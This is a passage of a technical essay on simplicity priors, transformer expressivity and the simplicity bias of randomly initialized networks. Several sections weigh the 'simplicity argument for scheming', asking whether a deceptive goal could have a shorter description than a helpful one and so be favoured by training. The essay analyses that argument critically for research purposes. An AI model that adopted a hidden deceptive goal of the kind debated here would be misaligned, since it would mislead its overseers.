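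A predictor receives the next symbol whatever it guessed, so its errors eventually correct a bad prior. AIXI receives only the results of the actions it takes, so a bad prior can persist if it prevents the actions that would correct it, though extra exploration can reduce this problem. The argument about goals has the same weakness as the dogmatic prior, because in both cases the hypotheses agree on everything the learner has observed.

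### Simplicity relative to what a learner already has

Ebtekar and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They grant that universal priors can be arbitrary on strings of any fixed length, and they give up on an absolute measure of simplicity. Instead, they measure how accessible something is from an *information vantage point*, which consists of a universal machine U and a store q of everything the learner already has. A program can look things up in q, and only the program's own length counts toward this measure.

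They illustrate this with ways of specifying the text of *Hamlet*. One can write out the whole play or send a compressed file. A reader with an internet connection needs only a short download command, and someone who has memorized the play needs only the words "Text of Hamlet".

The same device resolves much of the concern about the choice of programming language. If a better language is available to the learner, its interpreter is already in q, and a program needs extra bits only to specify the interpreter's address. Moving from binary lambda calculus to C might then add a few dozen bits instead of thousands.

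Write M^q(x) for the probability that U, with access to q, prints a string beginning with x when its program is a series of coin flips. The central theorem compares M^q with any rival predictor whose code is p. Apart from a constant that depends only on U, the log loss of M^q on x exceeds the rival's by at most

MI^q(p : x) = log2 of M^(p,q)(x) / M^q(x)

where M^(p,q) has access to both p and q. This quantity is the number of bits that p tells us about x beyond what q already tells us. Leaving out fixed factors, the proof is short:

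1. A machine with p in its store can run the rival, so M^p(x) is at least the rival's probability for x.
2. The excess loss of M^q is therefore at most log2 of M^p(x) / M^q(x).
3. Adding q to the store can't hurt, because a program can ignore it. So M^(p,q)(x) is at least M^p(x).
4. Putting this into step 2 gives the bound.

The older bound grows with the whole length of the rival's description, while this one grows only with the information that description contains about the data. If a rival's code contains infinitely many random digits unrelated to x, its description is infinitely long, but the new bound stays small. A rival can do much better than M^q only if its code already contains information about x that q lacks, and Ebtekar and colleagues prove that no short program can create such information.

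For prediction, this seems a good reply to the charge that the choice of U is arbitrary. One must still choose U, but some argue that one can choose it so that all the constants are small.

The theorem limits prediction loss, so it doesn't settle the ranking of goals. Two goals that produce the same behavior in training have the same loss there, and the theorem holds whichever has more weight. Their order depends on the store, q. Suppose goals A and B take 1,000 and 980 bits without a store, and q contains descriptions of both. A program then needs only an address for each, perhaps 12 bits for A and 15 for B, so A now has the shorter program. The lengths of the addresses depend on how q is organized as well as on what it contains. Ebtekar and colleagues give the example of Borges's Library of Babel, which holds every possible 410-page book but is useless as a store because directions to a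 particular book are as long as the book.

We also need to know whose store to use. A researcher may judge "maximize paperclips" to be a simple goal because the phrase is short for someone who knows English and has seen a paperclip. For a network, Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that q might contain common computing operations before training, and the training data or the learned weights after pretraining. Goals could rank very differently under these stores. A language model that has read millions of requests for help may have a short address for "do what the user wants", even though defining that goal from nothing would take a long program.

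The vantage point therefore replaces the choice of machine with a choice of store. This is still an improvement, because there is no mathematical reason to prefer one universal machine over another, while what a network has stored at a given stage of training is a fact about that network. But nobody has yet measured the lengths of the addresses for a helpful goal and a deceptive one, so a claim that one is 20 bits simpler than the other remains a guess.

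## Fixed size and fixed architecture: networks as bounded circuits

Belrose and Hubinger disagreed about whether a count over programs still applies to a network, whose structure, size and running time are fixed. The answer depends on what a network of fixed size can compute, and on whether a prior over objects of the same size still favors those with short descriptions.

### Counting the functions a network can compute

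A network with D weights of b bits each has 2^(Db) possible weight settings, so it can compute at most 2^(Db) functions. Li and Wang (2025) call Db the network's bit-size in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*.

There are 2^(2^n) yes-or-no functions of n binary digits, and as n grows this soon exceeds the number of functions that a network of fixed size can compute. A network with a trillion 16-bit weights has 2^(1.6 × 10^13) possible settings, and each setting computes one function. An input of 44 binary digits, less than six characters of text, has about 1.76 × 10^13 possible values, so there are more functions of that input than settings of the weights. On inputs of 60 digits, the network can compute fewer than one in 2^(10^18) of the functions.

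Nearly all the functions the network cannot compute are patternless. We can specify any function it can compute by describing the architecture and listing the weights, so the function's Kolmogorov complexity is at most Db plus the length of the architecture's description and a constant. A patternless function of 60 binary digits takes about 10^18 bits to specify. The Solomonoff prior assigns almost no probability to such functions, so leaving them out makes little difference to the comparison.

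The count is only an upper limit, because many settings compute the same function. If we swap two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, the output stays the same. A layer of 40 units can therefore be reordered in 40! ways, about 2^159, without changing the function. Some functions can also be computed with many weights having no effect on the output, while others need nearly all of them.

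### One pass through a transformer

Most language models are *transformers*. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each position. In every layer, an operation called attention moves information between positions. One run through all the layers, called a forward pass, produces the next token.

In a model with L layers, information can go through at most L stages during one pass, as He, Fan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ceiling of a Task*. A longer input increases the amount of computation within each layer but not the number of stages.

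Theorists compare such computations to Boolean circuits, in which signals travel from input to output through logic gates and never loop back. The *depth* of a circuit is the length of the longest path through it. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, use two classes of circuits to survey what is known. Both have a fixed depth, and their number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length:

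- AC⁰ circuits use AND, OR and NOT gates, and an AND or OR gate may have any number of inputs.
- TC⁰ circuits may also use majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1.

A circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so solving a problem takes a family of circuits, one for each length. The family is *uniform* if a simple program can build all of them. Without this condition, each circuit could have the answer to one case of the halting problem wired into it.

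Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in uniform TC⁰ in a single pass. They assumed that the number of bits in each stored value grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. Proofs of this kind replace each part of a layer with a small circuit. Attention averages over many positions, which requires majority gates, but each layer adds only a fixed depth to the circuit.

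If TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, then no such transformer can, in one pass, solve systems of linear equations of every size or decide for every grammar and string whether the grammar generates the string. Theorists generally believe that TC⁰ is smaller, but Kolaitis and Sengupta listed the question as open in August 2026. Merrill and Sabharwal caution that their limits apply only to sufficiently long inputs, so a particular transformer could solve every case up to some length.

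Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰*, showed that the limit holds even at precision far beyond what is practical. With a constant number of bits per value, transformers can solve only problems in AC⁰. These are upper limits, but Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, showed that transformers given enough blank filler tokens after the input solve exactly the problems in AC⁰ at constant precision and exactly those in TC⁰ at growing precision. The type of attention doesn't affect this, and neither does the width, as long as each position has enough bits to distinguish it from the others.

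Some of the excluded problems have very short programs. Suppose the input is a list of n rearrangements of five objects, each chosen from the 60 called even permutations, and the task is to find their combined effect. A single program of a few lines can do this for every n by keeping track of the current order and applying each rearrangement in turn. But under an assumption similar to the one above, no transformer of fixed depth can do it for all n in one pass. On long lists, such a transformer can do no better than guess, with a 1 in 60 chance of being right.

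He and colleagues trained small transformers on this task. Four-layer models that wrote down the running result after each item were right at every length from 8 to 128, and their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased those results. Models without written steps succeeded only on short lists, although those with more layers could handle longer ones.

The Solomonoff prior gives the few-line program the same weight however long the list is, whereas the prior of a single-pass network gives the function no weight once the list is too long for the network. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that this restriction might even help learning by narrowing the hypotheses, but say they have no evidence for this.

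### Written steps, loops and memory

A chain of thought is the reasoning a language model writes out before answering. Each new token becomes part of the input to the next pass, so writing t tokens allows t passes in sequence. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that a transformer can simulate t steps of a Turing machine by writing t tokens.

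A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. The transformer has no tape, but its written tokens can record what the machine did at each step. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe how it recovers the symbol the machine is about to read:

1. Add up all earlier movements along the tape to find the current cell.
2. Find the most recent step at which the machine was at that cell.
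3. Read off the symbol that the machine wrote there.

A *looped network* instead gets extra sequential steps by applying the same layers repeatedly before it produces an answer. The table gives the main results for inputs of length n, with precision that grows like log n.

| How the transformer runs | What it can compute |
|---|---|
| One pass | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n written steps | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
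| About n written steps | Anything a finite-state machine can, and nothing that takes much more than n² time |
| A number of written steps that is a power of n | Exactly P |
| About (log n)^d loops, with filler tokens | Exactly what majority circuits of depth (log n)^d can compute |
| Unlimited written steps | Anything a Turing machine can |

Even a small increase in the number of written steps can add power. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that transformers with about n^1.01 written steps can solve problems that no transformer can solve with about n. Loops can also add power without any written steps. According to *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026), earlier work showed that a number of layers proportional to log n is enough to tell whether two points in a graph are connected.

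Unlimited steps aren't enough for universality if memory is fixed, because a machine with fixed memory has only finitely many states. In Li and Wang's construction, the weights and their precision stay fixed while the context window, the stretch of text the model can use at once, grows. They proved that a window of s tokens gives such a transformer the same power as a Turing machine with about s memory cells. The window works as a queue in which each step removes the oldest token and adds a new one. A single transformer of this kind can compute any computable function if its prompt contains a suitable program. The weights act as an interpreter and don't need to encode the program.

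Deployed models have context windows of fixed size. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, argue that many proofs of universality therefore describe a family of models whose windows or precision grow with the length of the input. The computational power of a single fixed model depends on the software that manages its context. If the software replaces old text with a short summary, as several coding tools do, the system has only constant memory. If it adds new tokens to the end of a queue that can be longer than the window, memory grows in proportion to the input. A model that can run Python programs is part of a universal system whatever its weights are.

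So a network that writes or loops can represent many programs that a single pass can't. But its prior over those programs might still depend little on their length.

### Simplicity among programs of equal length

Lucius Bushnaq studied this question in *From SLT to AIT* (2025). He first considered a learner that predicts a series of yes-or-no labels, each from a given input. Its hypotheses are all programs of exactly T bits, each with the same prior weight, 2^(−T).

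The padding argument for the Solomonoff prior also applies here, so this prior favors simple behavior even though it has no explicit preference for simplicity. If T is one million, a rule that takes 2,000 bits has 2^998,000 equivalent programs, while a rule that takes 3,000 bits has 2^997,000.

He then limits memory and time. His bounded machine has a fixed number of memory cells and stops after t steps. For every program p that fits within these limits, he proves that

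expected loss of the mixture on N labels ≤ C(p) + expected loss of p on the same labels

where C(p) is the length of the shortest program on the bounded machine that makes the same predictions as p. The process that generates the labels may itself be too slow or too large for the machine. The bound is useful as long as some efficient program predicts the labels well.

Belrose had asked Hubinger for an example of his formalism with algorithms of a fixed size, and this is one. Fixed size does not by itself remove the preference for short descriptions. The limit on running time is only a cutoff, so it doesn't introduce a gradual preference for speed either. Two programs of the same length get the same weight even if one takes ten steps and the other takes nearly t. Under this prior, the extra time a program spends on the reasoning that scheming requires would not lower its weight unless the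 program exceeded the limit.

The choice of machine still matters, because moving to another bounded machine adds the length of an interpreter to the bound, and the new machine needs somewhat more time and memory. The interpreters in the previous section ranged from hundreds to many thousands of bits.

### Weight space in place of program length

Bushnaq's bound for networks replaces the count of programs with a volume. Suppose each of the D weights can lie anywhere in an interval of length L, so that all settings together form a D-dimensional cube. The learner starts with a uniform prior over the cube and updates by Bayes' rule. Choose any setting w* and a tolerance ε. Another setting *matches* w* if, for every possible input and label, the log2 of the probability it gives differs from that of w* by at most ε. Let C be −log2 of the fraction of the cube that matches. Then

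expected loss of the mixture on N labels ≤ C + Nε + expected loss of w* on the same labels

The proof closely resembles the one for Solomonoff's mixture:

1. The mixture gives the observed labels a probability equal to the average, over the whole cube, of the probability that each setting gives them.
2. Drop every setting that doesn't match w*. No term is negative, so this can only lower the total.
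3. Each remaining setting gives each label at least 2^(−ε) times the probability that w* gives it. Over N labels, that makes a factor of at least 2^(−Nε).
4. The remaining settings fill a fraction 2^(−C) of the cube. The mixture's probability is therefore at least 2^(−C) × 2^(−Nε) times that of w*, and taking −log2 of both sides gives the bound.

C takes the place of program length. If a function requires each of ten weights to lie within a particular 1/1,024 of its range, and the others can take any value, it fills a fraction 2^(−100) of the cube and its C is 100 bits. If it requires 300 weights to be that precise, C is 3,000 bits. The total number of weights doesn't affect C in either case. Bushnaq notes that the derivation also works for bell-curve priors, so we can apply it to the one-unit network described earlier. C is about 1.4 bits for "always 1", which had probability 3/8, and 3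 bits for "copy the input", which had probability 1/8.

The bound doesn't depend on where the inputs come from, so it still holds if they change after training, for example from outdoor to indoor photographs. This requires a matching setting to agree with w* on every input that might occur.

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory uses a similar volume. V(ε) is the fraction of weight space, measured by the prior, in which the average error on the training distribution is below ε. For small ε, −log2 V(ε) is approximately λ × log2(1/ε), where λ is the *learning coefficient*, so each halving of the allowed error adds about λ bits to −log2 V(ε).

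Suppose the error is u² + v² for two weights u and v. The settings with error below ε form a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ is 1. If v has no effect and the error is u², those settings form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is 1/2. In a regular model, where no weights are redundant in this way, λ is half the number of weights. Redundancy lowers λ, so researchers use it as a measure of a network's effective complexity.

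Bushnaq asks whether C also grows in proportion to log2(1/ε), and whether researchers could estimate it with the sampling methods they already use for λ. He presumes that C is usually smaller than −log2 V(ε), but this looks like a slip. If w* predicts the labels perfectly, every setting that agrees with it to within ε on all inputs also has an average error of at most ε. The region of matching settings is then no larger than the region of low-error settings, so C is at least −log2 V(ε).

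### Two conjectures

The proof of the network bound works for any family of functions with adjustable parameters, including polynomials, and what counts as simple depends on the family. Because the bound alone doesn't connect networks to programs, Bushnaq states two conjectures about translating between them.

The first claim is that a bounded universal machine's loss would exceed any network's by at most C, plus the length of a description of the network's architecture, plus a small allowance for rounding. Bushnaq guesses that something like this is true, because a machine with enough time and memory can simulate any network to the required precision.

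Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, have since proved a related result for a machine without limits on time or memory. They consider a Bayesian learner whose probabilities change smoothly with its weights and never fall below some positive minimum. They build a program that imitates the learner with random bits:

1. Start with the whole weight space as one cell.
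2. Before writing the t-th symbol, divide the cell until the log-probability of any symbol varies by at most 1/t² within it. At each division, use random bits to choose a smaller cell in proportion to its prior weight.
3. Draw the symbol from the probabilities at the center of the cell.

The errors 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … add up to π²/6, so the program gives any data the same probability as the learner does, to within a factor of about 5.2. The program is in Solomonoff's mixture, so the mixture's loss exceeds the learner's by at most a constant, however much data there is. If the data are independent samples and meet Watanabe's conditions, the upper bound on the mixture's loss for n samples includes the term λ log n. This supports the direction of the first conjecture, but not the version with limited time and memory.

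The second conjecture, which reverses the first, is that a Bayesian learner with a network architecture can match any bounded program, with an excess loss of at most the program's length plus the overhead of setting up a universal machine in the weights. Bushnaq thinks this is generally false, because many architectures can't simulate such a machine. Polynomials, for example, can't, and he doubts that a uniform prior over them resembles a prior over programs.

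He had hoped that the conjecture would hold for recurrent networks, which feed their own results back in as input, and for transformers that write out their steps. His plan, set out in an earlier post, *Proof idea*, was for some layers of a transformer to simulate a universal machine and the others to store its program. Each bit the program doesn't need should leave some weights free, so shorter programs should fill more of the weight space.

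The difficulty is keeping the unused weights from interfering with the computation, whatever values they take. Bushnaq's construction switches off the spare storage units with large negative constants, but other weights can switch them back on if their values are large enough. He also called the construction "stupidly inefficient at storing program code", and his bounds multiply the program's length by a factor greater than one.

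Such a factor is a more serious problem than an added constant because the shortfall grows with the length of the program, while an interpreter adds the same number of bits for every program. If the factor is 3, a 1,000-bit program is guaranteed a share of only about 2^(−3,000), and a 2,000-bit program a share of about 2^(−6,000), before counting the bits the machine adds. Bushnaq doesn't know whether a better construction would remove the factor or whether the architecture needs some further property.

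The simplicity argument for scheming depends on the second conjecture, because it goes from short descriptions to likely networks. If only the first conjecture holds, functions that fill a large share of weight space have fairly short programs, but a function with a short program may fill a tiny share or none. Even if both hold, translating between program length and share of weight space could add far more bits than the 15-bit difference in the numerical version of Hubinger's argument.

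In the comments on *Proof idea*, the mathematician Daniel Murfet argued that if a network can run stored programs, program length sets an upper bound on λ, because unused program bits leave weights free. But λ could be much lower than this bound, because the network may have a more efficient way to compute the same function than simulating a machine. Bushnaq agreed, and expected λ to be related more closely to circuit size than to program length for networks that run only once, without loops or written steps. In the task of combining n rearrangements, the circuit has to grow with n even though the program stays a few lines long.

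## Random initialization as a prior over functions

Bushnaq's conjectures concern which functions random weights would favor in principle. For small networks, researchers can draw the weights many times and count how often each function appears. These experiments show a strong preference for functions with regular outputs, but it is harder to tell whether that is a preference for short programs.

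### Counting the functions of random networks

Valle Pérez used a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units each, and one yes-or-no output. The units were ReLUs, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The experiment repeats three steps:

1. Draw all the weights at random.
2. Run the network on all 128 possible inputs, in numerical order, and write the outputs as a string of 128 bits. This string identifies the function.
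3. Add one to the count for that function.

In the largest sample, of 10^10 draws of random weights, some functions appeared many times. There are about 3 × 10^38 functions, so if all were equally likely, almost certainly none would have appeared twice. The frequencies fit Zipf's law, with the r-th most common function having a probability of about 1/(88.7 × r). The number 88.7 is the natural logarithm of the number of functions, so the law has no free parameters here. It gives the most common function about 1.1 percent of the draws and the thousandth about one draw in 89,000. If the law holds for every function, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, but 10^10 draws can test only the first ten. Replacing a normal distribution of weights with a uniform one, or changing its variance, made little difference.

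To test whether the common functions are simple, Valle Pérez needed a substitute for Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute. The main one was *Lempel-Ziv complexity*, which is based on a method of compressing files. The algorithm reads a string from left to right and cuts it into words. Each word continues for as long as its bits repeat a sequence that began earlier in the string, and ends with the first bit that breaks the repetition. The complexity of an n-bit string is log2(n) times the number of words, averaged over a forward and a backward reading. A constant string is an exception and gets log2(n), which is 7 bits for n = 128. At the same length, the alternating string 0101… has three words, "0", "1" and the rest of the string, so its complexity is 21 bits. A patternless string has many words and a complexity of more than 100 bits.

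In a sample of 10^8 draws, all the high-probability functions had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. The plot of frequency against complexity leaves out functions that appeared only once, because their true probability could be far below one in 10^8. Results were similar with other complexity measures, including the size of the smallest logical formula for the function and the share of inputs at which changing one digit changes the output.

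Part of the preference is for lopsided functions, which give the same answer for nearly all inputs. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, the preprint of their study of seven-input networks, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) cite a proof that, for a network with a single unit and no bias term, every possible number of 1s among the outputs is equally likely under weak assumptions about the weights. With seven inputs that number runs from 0 to 127, because the all-zero input always gives 0. The function "always 0" therefore has a probability of 1/128 by itself, while all the functions with exactly 64 ones share the same 1/128. The preference is not only for lopsided functions, since among functions with as many 0s as 1s, the one whose output string alternates was much more common than average.

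### Why likely functions have short descriptions

Valle Pérez explains the pattern with a bound that Dingle, Camargo and Louis published in 2018:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a × K̃(f) + b)

Here K̃ is a computable estimate of complexity, such as the Lempel-Ziv measure, and a and b are numbers that depend on the network but not on the function. If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the highest probability that a function can have. The reasoning is easier to follow with true Kolmogorov complexity in place of the estimate:

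1. The architecture and the distribution of weights have a short description. Call its length c bits.
2. A program that contains this description can work out the probability of every function, by trying all settings of the weights to some fixed precision.
3. From these probabilities it can build an efficient code, in which a function of probability P(f) has a codeword of about log2(1/P(f)) bits.
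4. The program and the codeword together specify f, so K(f) is at most about c + log2(1/P(f)).
5. Rearranging gives P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c), apart from a constant factor.

The argument is not specific to neural networks. Valle Pérez notes that the same bound works for maps as different as RNA folding and a formula for pricing financial options. The map must be nonlinear and simple compared with its typical output, it must send many inputs to the same output, and its outputs must not be mostly pseudorandom.

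The first condition becomes easier to meet as the number of inputs n grows, because the description of the network lengthens only with the logarithm of n, while a typical Boolean function of n inputs takes about 2^n bits to specify. At seven inputs the condition is doubtful. Any function can be written out in 128 bits, and a program that describes the network, computes the probabilities and builds the code could easily be longer than that. An interpreter for binary lambda calculus alone takes 232 bits. If c is that large, the bound on true Kolmogorov complexity rules nothing out. The theorem therefore does not guarantee the exponential fall measured in the seven-input experiment.

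The bound also doesn't imply that a network has any bias. If every function had the same probability, 2^(−128), step 5 would still hold, because no function is much more complex than 128 bits. Valle Pérez accepts that the theory only describes what a bias will look like if there is one.

### Simple functions that random networks rarely produce

An upper limit on a function's probability still allows some simple functions to be rare. Mingard and colleagues found one among functions of five binary digits. It outputs 1 when the last two digits are equal and 0 otherwise, so its 32 outputs are the pattern 1001 repeated eight times. It never appeared in 10^8 random draws.

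The comparison target, chosen as an ordinary simple function, was the pattern 0011 repeated eight times, which copies the fourth digit. Both strings split into four words, so both have a Lempel-Ziv complexity of 20 bits, and both rules take a few words to state in English. But a single unit can copy a digit, while computing whether two digits are equal takes more than one.

Mingard and colleagues argue that when a function is much rarer than the bound allows, the weights that produce it must be unusually regular. Few settings of the weights are regular, so all the simple but rare functions together have only a small share of the probability.

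That keeps the overall pattern intact, but it doesn't support an argument about one particular function. Like Bushnaq's first conjecture, the bound implies that likely functions have short descriptions, while the simplicity argument for scheming needs functions with short descriptions to be likely. A goal could have a very short description and still be unlikely under random initialization, as the equality of two digits is.

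### How strong the bias has to be

The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so a learner needs a steep bias toward simple functions to keep complex ones from dominating. Mingard and colleagues measured the total probability of all functions at each level of complexity. In their standard network, the probability of each function falls with complexity about as fast as the number of functions rises, so the network is about equally likely to produce a function at any level.

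A slightly weaker bias makes complex functions more likely in total than simple ones. Suppose the probability of each function falls with its complexity K as 2^(−0.9K) instead of 2^(−K). Between 20 and 120 bits of complexity, the number of functions grows by a factor of 2^100, but the probability of each falls by a factor of only 2^90. Functions at 120 bits are then 1,024 times as likely in total as those at 20 bits.

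To test this with a network whose bias they could change, Mingard and colleagues replaced the ReLUs with tanh units, whose output follows an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, and drew the weights from normal distributions with standard deviations from 1 to 8. At a standard deviation of 1, the prior closely resembled that of a ReLU network. At 8, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. But the average function's probability is only 3 × 10^(−39), so each of the simplest functions had a probability of around 3 × 10^(−14), and nearly all draws gave complex functions.

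The difference persisted after training. Once the networks had learned 64 of the 128 inputs, those that started with small weights had usually found a function simpler than the target, and those that started with large weights a more complex one. The large-weight networks made many more errors on the remaining inputs when the target was simple, but both kinds did badly when it was very complex. In another test, with 100 training inputs, none of the 10^4 runs from small weights gave a function with a complexity above about 70 bits, and none of the 10^4 runs from large weights gave one below it.

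This is better evidence than a correlation between simplicity and success in one network, because the experimenters changed the initial weights and prediction quality changed with them. The result also means that a "built-in" preference for simplicity can depend on a single number the programmer chooses.

### Activation, depth and architecture

Weight size matters for tanh networks because it determines what happens to small differences between inputs. With small weights, the signals from two different inputs become more alike from layer to layer, which physicists call the ordered regime. With large weights, in the chaotic regime, even nearly identical inputs drift apart until their outputs seem unrelated. ReLU networks don't have a chaotic regime of the same kind. Without bias terms, doubling all the weights of a ReLU network only multiplies its output by a positive number, so its yes-or-no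 answers stay the same.

In the extreme case the bias disappears. Mingard and colleagues prove this for tanh networks:

1. If the hidden layers are infinitely wide, the outputs on any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution.
2. As the depth and the size of the weights grow without limit, the correlation between the outputs on two different inputs falls to zero.
3. Normally distributed outputs that are uncorrelated are independent, and each is equally likely to be above or below zero.
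4. Each of the 2^128 functions of seven digits therefore has a probability of 2^(−128).

Such a network learns nothing about new inputs from its training data, like the observer in the nineteen-number example who started with equal weight on all rules. Nothing comparable happens with the Solomonoff prior, where a large enough gap in probability between a regular function and a patternless one remains after a change of programming language. In a network, larger initial weights can remove that gap entirely.

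*Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann et al., 2024) compares a wider range of network designs. Most of the networks take two numbers between −1 and 1 as input, so their outputs over a grid of inputs form a grayscale picture. The paper scores each picture by how rapidly its brightness varies, by the order of the polynomials needed to reproduce it, and by how well it compresses with a Lempel-Ziv program. The three scores largely agree.

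| Lowers complexity | Has no effect | Raises complexity |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and similar units | Number of units per layer | Tanh, sine and other units |
| Small weights | Size of the bias terms | Large weights |
| Layer normalization, which rescales the signals in each layer | | More layers |
| Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output | | Multiplying signals by one another |

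The effects of depth and weight size depend on the activation function. Virtually every random ReLU network produced a simple picture, whatever its depth and weight size, while tanh and sine networks produced far more complex pictures as either increased. Layer normalization removed the influence of weight size for every activation function. Valle Pérez had found that depth did affect ReLU networks with seven binary inputs. Going from no hidden layers to two made complex functions more common, probably because the network could express more of them. Between two and eight hidden layers, the distribution moved back towards simple functions.

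Teney and colleagues also built a network without any preference for slowly varying functions. It adds up sine waves of all frequencies, and its parameters set only the amplitude and phase of each wave. With random weights, its output looks like white noise. Gradient descent can train it like any other network, but the result is useless in practice. This network also has a short description, so a short description of the architecture isn't enough to produce a useful bias.

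Transformers combine residual connections and layer normalization, which favor simple functions, with attention, which multiplies signals by one another and favors more complex ones. Teney and colleagues report that transformers with random weights produce sequences of low complexity, and that changes to the architecture can raise or lower that complexity. They suggest that engineers settled on ReLUs, residual connections and normalization partly because these parts favor simple functions, although the usual explanation is that they make training numerically stable.

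### Wide networks and narrow functions

Since the number of units per layer has almost no effect on complexity, a wide network must still produce functions that a much smaller one could compute. Buzaglo and colleagues proved in 2024 that wide networks give extra probability to such functions. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) attributes this to redundant weights.

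Take a network with 20 binary inputs, one hidden layer of 40 units and one output. Each weight has 16 equally likely values, including zero, so specifying one weight takes 4 bits. Suppose a network with only three hidden units can compute some function f.

1. Each hidden unit has 20 incoming weights, a bias and one outgoing weight. Three units and the output's own bias therefore have 67 weights. A random draw gives three chosen units of the wide network the right values with probability 2^(−268).
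2. The other 37 units have no influence if their outgoing weights are zero. That has a probability of 2^(−148).
3. The 777 remaining weights lead into units without influence, so they can take any values.
4. The wide network therefore computes f with a probability of at least 2^(−416).

The whole network has 881 weights, or 3,524 bits. If f required an exact value for every weight, its probability would be close to 2^(−3,524). Making the network wider barely changes the comparison, because each extra hidden unit adds 88 bits to the whole network but lowers the guaranteed probability of f by a factor of only 2^4.

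This also limits how much data a learner needs. If f is the correct function, the learner that draws random weights until they fit the training data needs at most 2^416 draws on average. Pakman and colleagues explain that it behaves roughly as if it were choosing among 2^416 hypotheses. The number of examples it needs to generalize is then proportional to 416, not 3,524. This explains how a network with far more weights than examples can avoid overfitting.

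The 416 bits count the weights that matter, not the length of a program. A few lines of code can compute parity, which is whether a list of digits contains an odd number of 1s, for lists of any length. The usual network for the parity of 20 digits has one hidden layer of about 20 units, which brings the guaranteed bits to about 1,850, and this number grows with the length of the list. The bound is therefore closer to a measure of circuit size, which Bushnaq expected to matter more than program length in networks that run only once.

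### Tests on larger networks

Counting how often a function appears in a random sample is a useful way to estimate its probability only when functions can repeat. A thousand images can be labeled yes or no in 2^1,000 ways, and no sample would contain a repeat. The outputs of very wide random networks follow a joint normal distribution, and Valle Pérez used this to estimate the probability of any set of labels by calculation. For ten images of handwritten digits, the calculated probabilities agreed very well with the frequencies in 10^7 random draws.

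The calculation gave the same pattern for a network with four convolutional layers, a type designed for images. With 1,000 photographs from CIFAR-10 and 250 random draws of the weights, the more probable sets of answers were simpler. Complexity here meant an estimate of how often a small change to an image changes the answer. Valle Pérez also replaced a growing share of the correct labels on 10,000 images with random ones, and the probability that random weights would reproduce all the labels fell by many orders of magnitude.

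Mingard and colleagues also varied the size of the initial weights in experiments on images of handwritten digits. In ten-layer tanh networks, doubling the standard deviation of the initial weights from 1 to 2 greatly increased the prior probability of complex functions. Larger initial weights and more layers also led to more errors after training.

More recent work counts settings of the weights directly. Pakman and colleagues studied image networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each of which could be only +1 or −1. Random draws would practically never fit 600 training images, so they used a method from statistical physics. It moves between settings by flipping a few weights at a time and keeps a running estimate of how many settings give each level of training and test accuracy. It accepts moves to levels with fewer settings and often rejects moves to levels with more, so it eventually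 spends equal time at all levels and the estimates become accurate.

Pakman and colleagues tested how well a typical parameter setting that fits the training data performs on new images. One earlier study, with at most 32 training examples, had found that random networks that fit the data generalize worse than trained ones, while another, with much more data, had found that they often do as well or better. Pakman and colleagues compared 30, 300 and 600 training images, and the advantage of gradient training generally shrank as the number rose. So with enough data, the prior accounts for much of the generalization in these networks, whether or not gradient training samples from it.

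These results extend the evidence for a bias towards regular functions from inputs of seven binary digits to real images. They are weaker evidence about program length. A prior that merely favoured functions giving similar answers to similar images would also make correct labels more probable than random ones. Under such a prior, most parameter settings that fit the training images might also do well on new ones.

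### From Lempel-Ziv complexity to a universal prior

Valle Pérez suggested in 2018 that neural networks might "intrinsically approximate universal induction", but noted that the connection needed more theoretical work. Mingard and colleagues were more cautious in 2023. They wrote that networks are computable and so "cannot reproduce a universal distribution", and found only an "interesting qualitative similarity", in that both kinds of prior include all hypotheses in principle and favor simple ones exponentially. In the published article, they say that there may be fruitful links with Solomonoff induction, and that much of the progress in large models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that training introduces, beyond the simplicity bias at initialization.

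Lempel-Ziv complexity is a weak substitute for program length because it detects little except repetition. Consider a function of 20 binary digits whose 1,048,576 outputs are the first binary digits of π. A program of perhaps a thousand bits can print them all, so the Solomonoff prior gives the function a weight of at least 2^(−1,000). Their Lempel-Ziv complexity is around a million bits because they contain almost no repetition. If the network prior follows Lempel-Ziv complexity, it gives the function a weight smaller by a factor of roughly 2^(1,000,000). Valle Pérez expects that networks will not predict the outputs of a good pseudorandom generator, which also has a short program.

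Trained networks can learn some regularities that the Lempel-Ziv measure misses. When the target was a function produced by another random network, they predicted it better than chance even if its Lempel-Ziv complexity was at the maximum. On truly random targets they did no better than chance. But networks do not necessarily learn the regularities that allow a function to have a short program. Mingard and colleagues found that they can do worse than chance on parity. Teney and colleagues class modular arithmetic, the "clock" arithmetic of the nineteen-number example, as a complex function that networks learn better when their bias toward simplicity is weaker. Parity and modular arithmetic both have very short programs, but their outputs change with almost every small change to the input.

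Sterkenburg had these experiments in mind when he objected to using compression programs as stand-ins for K. He finds it interesting that the prior of some networks resembles the distribution behind a popular compression algorithm, and that this prior suits real data. But he says that calling the prior a proxy for "the" universal simplicity prior "does not seem very useful, or even meaningful". He thinks it is more useful to ask what this particular prior assumes and for which data those assumptions are appropriate.

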